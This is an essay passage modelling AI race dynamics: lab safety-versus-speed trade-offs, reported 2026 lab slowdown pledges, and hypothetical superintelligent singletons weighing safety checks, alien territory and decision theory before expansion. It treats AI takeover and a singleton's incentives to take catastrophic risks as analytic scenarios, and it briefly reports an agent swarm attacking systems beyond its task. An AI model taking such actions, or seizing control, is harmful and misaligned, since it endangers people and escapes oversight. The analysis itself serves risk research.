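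Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point becomes one point more likely to win, and winning is worth *s* to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. For any number of teams, the balance is at

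*s* = μ / (*en*),

and everyone takes full precautions if μ is at least *en*.

Now suppose the teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.6. The weaker team could match that only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster if it won, so it doesn't try. If the stronger team chose 0.4, the weaker team could win while still taking some precautions. The stronger team therefore stays at 0.3, and there is a 70% chance of disaster even though it wins. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

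The next table gives the chance of disaster for several other races, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
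| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind skimps too. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and his co-authors consider a single choice, whereas firms that want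 to go slowly together for years need some way to see whether the other is cheating.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the model predicts when capabilities are public, since the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

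By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the whole AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the plan and promised to admit evaluators too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

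On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and was moving engineers from capabilities to safety. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, including a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws.

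The companies' existing arrangements are voluntary. In September they signed an accord at the White House, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that those three companies are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight.

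The six-week delay shows that a laboratory can sometimes slow down alone, but it is a small concession, and Amodei himself thinks only a law can make everyone comply. The calls to slow down may also be self-interested. Ya Libnan's article quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to follow the rules and small ones can't. If he is right, calling for a slower race helps large laboratories beat smaller ones.

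### A month on Earth and a month in space

Armstrong and his co-authors give the whole prize to the first team to finish, because they assume the first AI will be extremely powerful. That may exaggerate the advantage of finishing first, since several companies were still competing at the end of 2026. But if the first superintelligence takes control of the world, a laboratory that finishes a month late could lose everything.

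A singleton with neighbours a billion light years away on every side loses about three billionths of its territory for each year it delays its launch, or 2.5 parts in ten billion for each month. With a six-week delay like Anthropic's, it would lose about 3.5 parts in ten billion.

The model can also be used to estimate how much weaker the pressure on the singleton is. Suppose skipping a thousand-year check adds ten percentage points to the risk of a flawed successor and gains three millionths of the singleton's territory. The gain is about 1/33,000 of the loss. Laboratories that don't know their capabilities stop cutting corners when μ reaches *en*, where the gain from reducing safety below 1 equals the loss. The singleton is like a team whose μ is about 33,000 times that threshold.

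*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the pressure to race into three parts: discounting (preferring benefits sooner), the hazard a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A patient singleton barely discounts. It also faces almost no contest, unless a neighbour can conquer latecomers or the gain comes from faster probes rather than an earlier launch.

Fear can still make people accept far more risk than the contest justifies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A singleton that reasoned this way would accept far too much risk, because its break-even risk for skipping the check is three in a million.

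Competition does usefully limit how long a laboratory can pause for safety, and a singleton has no such limit at home. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, imagines a developer that is about a year ahead and pauses for six months to double-check its safety mechanisms. He considers this pause fairly harmless because competitors would eventually catch up if it went on. Nobody would catch up with a singleton for hundreds of millions of years, so it needs its own rule for when to stop checking, or it might never launch.

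### Who suffers from the mistake

In the laboratory model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. This weakens a team's reason to be careful, since its own care gives it little protection if a careless team wins.

*To regulate or not* (2019) makes a different assumption that fits a singleton better: only unsafe developers risk suffering a disaster. Developers must complete a certain number of steps, and the safe ones use extra resources and move more slowly. A singleton that launches a flawed successor likewise ruins mainly its own future. A neighbour a billion light years away keeps its territory, and may gain some if the careless singleton destroys itself before launch.

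Runaway probes are a partial exception, because the singleton's mistake would also harm its neighbours if the probes attacked occupied galaxies. If the probes stopped at the border, the neighbours would lose no more than they would have lost to the singleton's intended successor.

Vacuum decay is a much clearer exception, where the comparison with laboratories works well. A singleton that had to decide immediately and counted only its own territory might run an experiment with a 1% chance of triggering the decay, because increasing its speed from 90% to 91% of light speed would gain it 1.7% more territory.

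But if neighbouring singletons start a billion light years apart, each has about 520 others within five billion light years. If all of them take the same gamble and the results are independent, the chance that none sets off the decay is 0.5%. They wouldn't gain territory from each other, because all of them would be travelling at 91% of the speed of light and the borders would stay where they were. The furthest bubbles would take more than five billion years to arrive, but nearly every singleton would eventually lose the territory it had raced for.

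The results might not be independent. If the 1% reflects ignorance about physics, the experiment is either fatal everywhere or safe everywhere. The overall risk is then much lower, but the temptation to run it is stronger, because a singleton that expects its neighbours to try the experiment anyway can reason that its own restraint would only postpone the disaster. A laboratory might similarly say that somebody else will build the dangerous AI if it doesn't.

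### Rivals that cannot answer

Altman answered Amodei's first essay within hours. Laboratories can also hire each other's staff, test each other's products and read each other's announcements, so one laboratory's actions may change what the others do next.

Rivals' reactions to each other can make a race worse. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is less attractive than it looks because it makes the other side more likely to race. Its opponents see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each side whatever the other does.

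That reply doesn't work for distant singletons. Suppose two of them, a billion light years apart, launch at the same moment at 90% of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, their frontiers meet after about 556 million years, but news of each launch takes a billion years to reach the other's home. The outposts nearest the border see the rival coming about 29 million years before they meet. They can use that time to prepare, but the warning comes too late to make either singleton launch earlier.

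A singleton's haste therefore can't provoke a faster launch by a rival at that distance. The singleton also can't know whether it is ahead or behind, so it lacks the information that made the experiment's participants reckless. In the terms used by Armstrong et al., each singleton knows its own capability and has to guess everyone else's.

The same distance rules out a treaty. Amodei can propose common limits, ask for inspectors and check a year later whether OpenAI has kept its promise. Two singletons would need two billion years to exchange a proposal and a reply, and their frontiers would have met long before then.

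### Waiting together without talking

If every singleton waited an extra thousand years, the borders between them would not move, and each would lose only what a civilization without rivals loses by waiting. Ord estimates that the expansion of space puts about 0.2 millionths of the galaxies out of reach in that time. The loss would probably be smaller here, because the borders are well inside the cosmic horizon. If only one singleton waited, it would lose about three millionths.

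Suppose the extra thousand years of checking would lower the risk of a flawed successor by *b*. If *b* is more than about three millionths, a singleton should wait whatever its neighbours do. If *b* is below 0.2 millionths, no singleton should wait. The prisoner's dilemma exists only between those values, where each singleton does better by launching but all would do better if they all waited.

Most useful checks are far above that range, so the singleton doesn't need anyone's cooperation to justify them. Cooperation matters only near the end of the check, when little risk remains. In the example with a starting risk of 10% and a *T* of 100 years (*T* measures how slowly checking reduces the risk), cooperation would lengthen the best wait from about 1,270 years to 1,540 and make each singleton better off by about two parts in ten million.

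Singletons have more to gain from an agreement when checking is slow. With a *T* of 10 million years, singletons that race each other wait about 12 million years and launch with a 3% risk of catastrophe. If they could agree, they would wait 39 million years and launch with a 0.2% risk. Their total expected loss, including the galaxies that become unreachable while they wait, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. They would also gain enormously by agreeing not to run the vacuum-decay experiment.

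Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that two parties who can never talk to each other in time can still cooperate if they think alike. In an example he adapts from Douglas Hofstadter, twenty people receive the same letter and must reply without talking to each other. Answering C adds $2 to each of the other 19 people's payoffs, while answering D adds $5 to one's own.

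Whatever the others do, D earns you $5 more. But everyone gets $38 if all answer C, and only $5 if all answer D. If the other 19 were exact copies of you, they would all give the same answer as you, so C would be better. C can be better even if they aren't exact copies. If answering C makes you expect each of the others to be *q* more likely to answer C, it raises the amount you expect to get from them by 38*q* dollars. That is more than the $5 you give up if *q* is above about 13%.

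Decision theorists disagree about whether *q* should count. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter. Your answer can't affect what the others write, so the theory recommends D, and it gives a singleton no reason to wait for its neighbours' sake. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Your choosing C is evidence that people who think like you are choosing C too, and the same reasoning can count in favour of a singleton waiting.

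For the singleton, *q* is how much its own decision to wait should raise its estimate of the chance that each neighbour waits. An evidential reasoner should wait the extra thousand years if *b*, in millionths, is more than about

3 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2.

With no correlation, the threshold is about three millionths. If *q* is one half, it falls to 1.7 millionths. This modest change matters only to a singleton that has nearly finished checking.

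It makes far more difference to the vacuum-decay experiment. If the singleton's decision to run the experiment is evidence that each of its 520 neighbours is one percentage point more likely to run it, the singleton should expect about five extra experiments. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, so together they add a risk of about 5%, three times the 1.7% of territory it hoped to gain. An evidential reasoner would therefore refuse to run an experiment that a causal reasoner might run.

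### What happens when you learn too much

Knowledge about the other side can destroy this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld imagines that you are about to post your C when a postal worker, who is very good at predicting replies, tells you that 18 of the other 19 people will answer D. Your own answer now gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so under evidential decision theory you should answer D. If the worker tells everyone something similar, everyone defects.

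For this reason, he doesn't expect the argument to be much use on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own decisions. Amodei doesn't need to use his own decisions to predict Altman's. A singleton that can't see its neighbours has little other evidence, so the argument is stronger for singletons than for laboratories.

If a singleton that reasons evidentially saw a rival launch, it would no longer have a reason to wait on that rival's account, because its own choice would no longer be evidence about what the rival will do. An updateless decision theory instead recommends whatever policy would have looked best before the singleton saw the launch. If the singleton would have wanted everyone like it to continue safety checks even after seeing a rival, it continues them.

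Oesterheld's example of updateless reasoning is a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, you are asked to pay $100. If it lands heads, you get $10,000, but only if a reliable predictor predicts that you would have paid after tails. An updateless agent pays after tails because, before the toss, a promise to pay is worth $4,950 on average, even though paying after tails only loses the agent $100.

Causal reasoners have a partial substitute, which is to bind themselves in advance. Someone who knows that a machine will copy them tonight has a causal reason to commit now to cooperating with the copies, because the commitment will shape all of them. A singleton could use this method to stop its own future outposts from racing each other, but it can't bind aliens this way because it didn't make them.

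Alien singletons with different goals might still face the same calculation about borders, and Oesterheld argues that agents with different values can reason alike about cooperation. But he also says that real correlations will often be weaker than those in his thought experiments. A singleton that uses causal decision theory or never considers its neighbours won't cooperate in this way, and these are the singletons whose restraint would matter most. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this field, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, the subject is not one of the institute's current research priorities.

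### Norms nobody announced

Bostrom's "cosmic host" extends the idea from single decisions to rules. The host is the entity or group whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilizations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. Its members could coordinate by modelling each other's choices, even without contact. If they have settled on norms, a newcomer may have moral and self-interested reasons to follow them, and a superintelligence should be better than humans at working out what those norms are.

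Bostrom is writing about what kind of AI humans should build, and doesn't say what the host's norms would require of a singleton that wants to settle space. A ban on experiments that could destroy the neighbours is an obvious candidate, since almost any member would want the others to obey it. A norm about launch dates seems less likely, since Bostrom suggests that a century either way is negligible on an astronomical timescale. He thinks the host might dislike long delays in building superintelligence, because it might then never be built, but that worry no longer applies once a singleton exists.

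A singleton might also want to prove its good behaviour to anyone it meets later, but delaying its launch would be poor proof. A neighbour that knows where the singleton started and how fast its frontier moves can calculate when it launched, but can't tell whether it chose to wait a thousand years or wasn't ready sooner.

A superintelligence might give better evidence by sparing its creators. If it could have wiped them out but left them alive and free, it has shown that it can tolerate weaker neighbours. A stronger civilization that cared about this might then treat it better, so even a superintelligence with no affection for its creators might keep them alive, especially as killing them is irreversible and it can't be sure who will ask about them later.

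Leaving the solar system alone is a weak signal because it requires so little sacrifice. A singleton with half a million galaxies would give up roughly one part in 10¹⁷ of its stars, which even a ruthless one could spare. A ruthless singleton could also fake the evidence, or keep its creators in conditions they would hate and present them as content. A visitor with advanced technology might prefer to inspect the singleton's design. But a singleton that allowed this would reveal its weaknesses, and it might not be able to tell whether the visitor's design was genuine.

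The neighbours also may not reward kindness. If selection among expanders has favoured the ruthless, a newcomer may meet civilizations that see a spared species as a sign of weakness, or don't notice it at all. A singleton that reasons evidentially could even favour ruthlessness, because acting ruthlessly would be evidence that it resembles the civilizations that survived. But that would be a poor reason to skip a safety check, because acting like a survivor won't fix a flaw in the successor's design. A singleton that already knows how its successor works can judge the design's chances directly.

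## How the superintelligence's goals change the answer

So far we have assumed that the singleton values all its own galaxies equally and places no value on galaxies that aliens hold. On those assumptions, with neighbours a billion light years apart, its break-even risk for skipping the thousand-year check is about three in a million. The figure would be different if the singleton had other goals.

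### Galaxies that aliens hold

In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson argues that humanity's extinction would not end all value in the universe. If grabby aliens are coming, the universe will be full of complex creatures who choose to live, whatever happens on Earth. Humanity would then be responsible only for its descendants' lives over roughly the next billion years, before they meet anyone, and for its influence on the mix of cultures afterwards.

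A singleton that agreed would put some value on alien territory. Let *a* be the value of a galaxy held by aliens when one of the singleton's own is worth 1, and let *s* be the share of its territory that aliens would take after a self-inflicted catastrophe. If haste gains a small fraction *g* of territory at the aliens' expense, the real gain is only *g*(1 − *a*). A catastrophe loses the whole territory but hands a share *s* of it to aliens, so the real loss is 1 − *as*. Dividing the gain by the loss gives a break-even risk of

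*g* × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *as*).

The fraction on the right is a new, unpublished calculation. If *s* is 1, the fraction equals 1 for any *a* below 1, because aliens get every galaxy the singleton loses, whether through delay or catastrophe. If *a* and *s* are both one half, the fraction is 0.67, so the singleton should be more cautious. If alien territory is as bad as the singleton's own is good (*a* = −1) and *s* is one half, the fraction is 1.33, so the singleton can take slightly more risk.

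With neighbours on every side, *s* should be high. The neighbours would reach the abandoned galaxies at least 250 million years later than the singleton on average, and at Bostrom's rate about a quarter of the value would go to waste in the meantime. *s* would then be roughly 0.75, or nearly 1 if little goes to waste.

In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Maxime Riché's best guess of *s* for humanity is 84%, and his conservative estimate is 64%. Both depend on a form of evidential decision theory in which a civilization counts the choices of its exact copies as well as its own. More copies exist where civilizations are common, so crowded worlds get more weight. A purely causal reasoner ignores the copies, and its choices matter most in worlds where it is alone and could have nearly everything. Riché finds that the claim that others would take over most of the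 territory is mostly wrong for such a reasoner.

In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming*, he also guesses at *a*, suggesting that other civilizations would produce 95 to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity's would. Taking a galaxy from a civilization that would use it almost as well achieves very little, so with *s* at 84%, this estimate cuts the break-even risk to between a quarter and a seventeenth of its usual value.

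Those percentages mostly reflect our ignorance about how humanity compares with aliens. Riché treats both as random draws from the civilizations able to expand, and expects similar value from each unless we learn that we are different. Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues similarly in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*. He thinks anyone who cares morally about cows and shrimp can hardly exclude advanced aliens without "planetism", and that we have no reason to expect humans to be far from average.

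This is reasonable for somebody who wants worthwhile lives to exist, no matter whose they are. But if a superintelligence wanted to fill space with copies of one particular molecule, probably no alien would share that goal. In that case *a* is practically zero, and the break-even risk stays at three in a million.

Jim Buhler argues in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that researchers should study alien values, partly because those values determine whether our part of the universe would be better in our hands or theirs. A commenter replies that a superintelligence descended from humans will be better at studying them than we are. A singleton could work on estimating *a* during the thousand-year check. It might also put some value on alien territory even if it doesn't share the aliens' goals. A comment on *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of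 reducing different* argues from evidential cooperation that leaving room for other value systems is evidence that agents elsewhere leave room for yours.

### A catastrophe that stays at home

The post that prompted this comment distinguishes human extinction from AI takeover. If a biological or nanotechnological disaster wiped out humanity, aliens could eventually use the empty galaxies, whereas a rogue AI would probably keep them for itself. This distinction matters more to a singleton than the exact value of *a*. Another commenter calculates that if aliens would otherwise take 70% of the space, and their use of it is as good as ours, preventing a worthless AI takeover is about three times as valuable as preventing extinction.

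The singleton's main danger, a flawed successor that expands, is of the second kind. The successor keeps the aliens out, so *s* is zero and the multiplier is 1 − *a*. If *a* is 0.9, the break-even risk for skipping the check falls to 0.3 in a million.

A singleton that values aliens should therefore design its successor so that, if it fails, it does not spread through space. Riché describes a similar aim for humanity, which is to make a misaligned AI less likely to spread. With his figures of 0.9 for *a* and 0.84 for *s*, a successor that breaks down before launch loses only about a quarter as much value as one that fills the territory with something worthless.

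This can reverse the choice between two designs. Suppose one design has a 90% chance of expanding and an 81% chance of both expanding and being sound, while a more hesitant design has an 80% chance of expanding and a 76% chance of both. If empty territory is worth nothing, the first design is better. If aliens would recover three quarters of the value, the first is worth 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.885, and the hesitant one is worth 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.91.

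Vacuum decay would destroy the aliens' territory too. If the singleton has 520 neighbours within reach of the decay and values each of their territories at half its own, setting it off loses 261 times the value of what the singleton could have held. Counting the aliens' territory lowers the break-even risk for an experiment that raises the singleton's speed from 90% to 91% of light speed from 1.6% to about 0.003%. If the singleton instead considers each alien territory as bad as its own is good, destroying everything is an improvement, so it has a reason to trigger the decay on purpose.

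A single number for *a* may be too crude, though. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares suspects that meeting aliens would be good for humans even though humans would control less space. A commenter objects that a civilization that wanted such company could simulate evolution and befriend whoever emerged. If aliens are valuable because they are different, the first few civilizations add a lot of value, but giving them a few extra galaxies adds very little. The singleton could then value having alien neighbours and still want to claim every galaxy on the border.

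Hanson's second concern, influence on the mix of cultures, doesn't depend only on territory either. He thinks it will depend on whether others find us worth emulating, or whether we can force them to copy us. Being larger would help a singleton force its neighbours to copy it, but one that hoped to persuade them would gain more from thinking its goals through.

### When twice the territory is not worth twice as much

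Even if alien territory is worthless, the value of the singleton's own may not grow in proportion to its volume. Let *V*(*t*) be the value of expanding for a time *t*. Accepting a risk *p* of ruin for one more second is worthwhile if *p* is less than

1 − *V*(*t*) / *V*(*t* + 1).

If value is proportional to volume, *V* grows as *t*³, and the largest risk worth taking to gain one second is about 3/*t*, with *t* in seconds. After 500 million years of expansion, that is roughly two in ten quadrillion. Another second adds proportionally less to a larger expansion, so a singleton expecting a huge future should take less risk for each extra second. If value doubled every second instead, the acceptable risk would be one half regardless of the territory's size.

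The table shows the thousand-year check for several such goals. The logarithmic case assigns zero value to holding one galaxy and assumes a final territory of about 560,000 galaxies.

| How value depends on territory | Break-even risk for skipping the check |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the number of galaxies | 0.2 in a million |
| Proportional to volume | 3 in a million |
| Proportional to the square of volume | 6 in a million |
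| Halves with every 6,600 years of delay | 10% |
| Halves with every second of delay | practically 100% |

A 10% risk would be justified only if the last 6,600 years of a 500-million-year expansion were worth as much as everything before them. It is unclear whether any plausible goal would make them that valuable.

The number of happy lives grows roughly in proportion to territory, since twice the material supports about twice as many. Value might grow faster if a larger civilization gains from connections between its parts, because the number of possible connections grows as the square of its size. But that would only double the break-even risk, and most galaxies in the territory would be too far apart to exchange many messages. Research progress probably grows more slowly than territory. If each further step takes twice as much computing, doubling the territory allows only one more step,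 so progress grows logarithmically.

Quantum computers look more promising, because each extra quantum bit roughly doubles the memory an ordinary computer needs to describe their state. But measuring *n* quantum bits gives at most *n* ordinary bits of information, so the value a superintelligence gets from them would grow exponentially only if it valued the hidden state itself.

A badly designed goal is the best candidate for one that would favor speed over safety. Imagine a superintelligence that wants to make the number in a memory register as large as possible. Each extra binary digit doubles the largest number the register can hold, so one more atom of memory could be worth nearly a 50% risk of losing everything. A whole extra galaxy would justify almost any gamble. This superintelligence would hurry if that gained it even a little memory. It might also find a more compact way to write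 large numbers, and then its score would depend more on notation than on how much territory it held.

Exponential goals can cause problems even for a singleton that only suspects it has one. If it averages the raw values of its possible goals, a one-in-a-trillion chance that it has the exponential goal will outweigh everything else. But values from different goals have no common unit. If the singleton rescales each possible goal so that the best attainable outcome is worth 1, a one-in-a-million chance of having the exponential goal raises the break-even risk from about three in a million to four.

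The goal of raising the average welfare of everyone who exists favours patience for a different reason. Tristan Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk considers an average utilitarian, which has this goal. Such an agent can do little in a crowded universe, because it controls a tiny share of all minds there. If it reasons non-causally, it should therefore mostly act as though nobody else will expand. The relevant loss from waiting is then Ord's small loss from cosmic expansion.

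If trade offers high enough returns, an average utilitarian should act as though rivals exist, because it could influence their resources as well as its own. In one version of Cook's model, 37% of the volume held by others offers a favourable trade, and 14% offers one that returns at least double.

### Goals that one solar system can satisfy

A superintelligence might want only to protect one planet or to prove a particular theorem. It would then gain nothing from more galaxies, and delay would harm its goals only through *q*, the yearly chance of a conquest that launching would prevent. If *q* is zero, it never has to launch.

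A singleton that doesn't want territory should check for about 1,150 years if *q* is one in 100 million, the starting risk is 10% and *T* is 100 years. One that wants galaxies should check for about 1,125 years under the same conditions. The difference is small because the risk of attack already made up most of the expected loss from delay.

The modest singleton could more safely skip the intergalactic successor and rely on defences close to home. Distant galaxies might still serve as a buffer or a refuge, and perhaps holding a full territory would lower the singleton's lifetime chance of conquest from 2% to 1%. If that protection is proportional to volume, launching a thousand years early secures about three millionths of the one-percentage-point reduction, which justifies an added risk of only three in 100 million.

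A goal confined to one planet can still reward expansion if it has no time limit. By Ord's figure for the energy black holes could extract from matter, the Sun's mass could supply the Sun's present output for about 850 billion years. A singleton that wants to keep one planet running for that long has enough fuel in its own solar system. If it wants to keep the planet running for as long as physics allows, every additional star is more fuel, and the value it can achieve is again proportional to the territory it holds.

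### Goals that turn expansion back into a contest

If the superintelligence wants a larger share of space than its neighbours, the answer stays the same, because the total is fixed and each galaxy still counts equally. The answer changes if it wants the largest territory of all, because second place is then worth nothing to it. That situation is close to the race between laboratories with maximum enmity.

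However, the finish is unlikely to be close. Suppose the rivals' starting dates are scattered at random over 200 million years, everyone travels at the same speed, and whoever starts first ends up largest. A head start of *h* years then raises the singleton's chance of coming first by *h* divided by 200 million, however many rivals there are. The table compares this gain with the singleton's original chance. It treats an increase from 90% to 91% of light speed as a head start of 6.1 million years, the time saved over 500 million light years.

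| Rivals to outrank | Break-even risk for skipping the thousand-year check | Break-even risk for the extra speed | Best length of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 6% | 1,150 years |
| 10 | 0.006% | 25% | 980 years |
| 520 | 0.26% | 94% | 600 years |

Skipping the check is still a bad idea unless it adds very little risk. But the singleton should accept up to a 94% chance of destroying itself to get the faster engine. Against 520 rivals, it has only one chance in 521 of coming first, and the engine raises that to about 3%. It has little to lose, like the weakest laboratory in a race, which may take no precautions at all.

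A singleton might also want only to keep aliens out. Self-destruction still matters to it, because its neighbours would take the empty galaxies. Its break-even risk is *g*/*s*, or three in a million if the neighbours would take everything. A flaw in the successor's other goals doesn't matter, as long as the successor expands and defends its territory. Most of the thousand-year check would be pointless, and the singleton could launch as soon as it was confident that the probes worked.

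If the singleton also wanted to stop new rivals from arising, it would have to reach young civilizations before they launched. Suppose one new expander arises every billion years in the region the singleton could hold. A thousand-year delay would then add a one-in-a-million chance that another launches before the singleton reaches it. Even this singleton would have time to make sure its successor won't befriend the civilizations it finds instead of stopping them.
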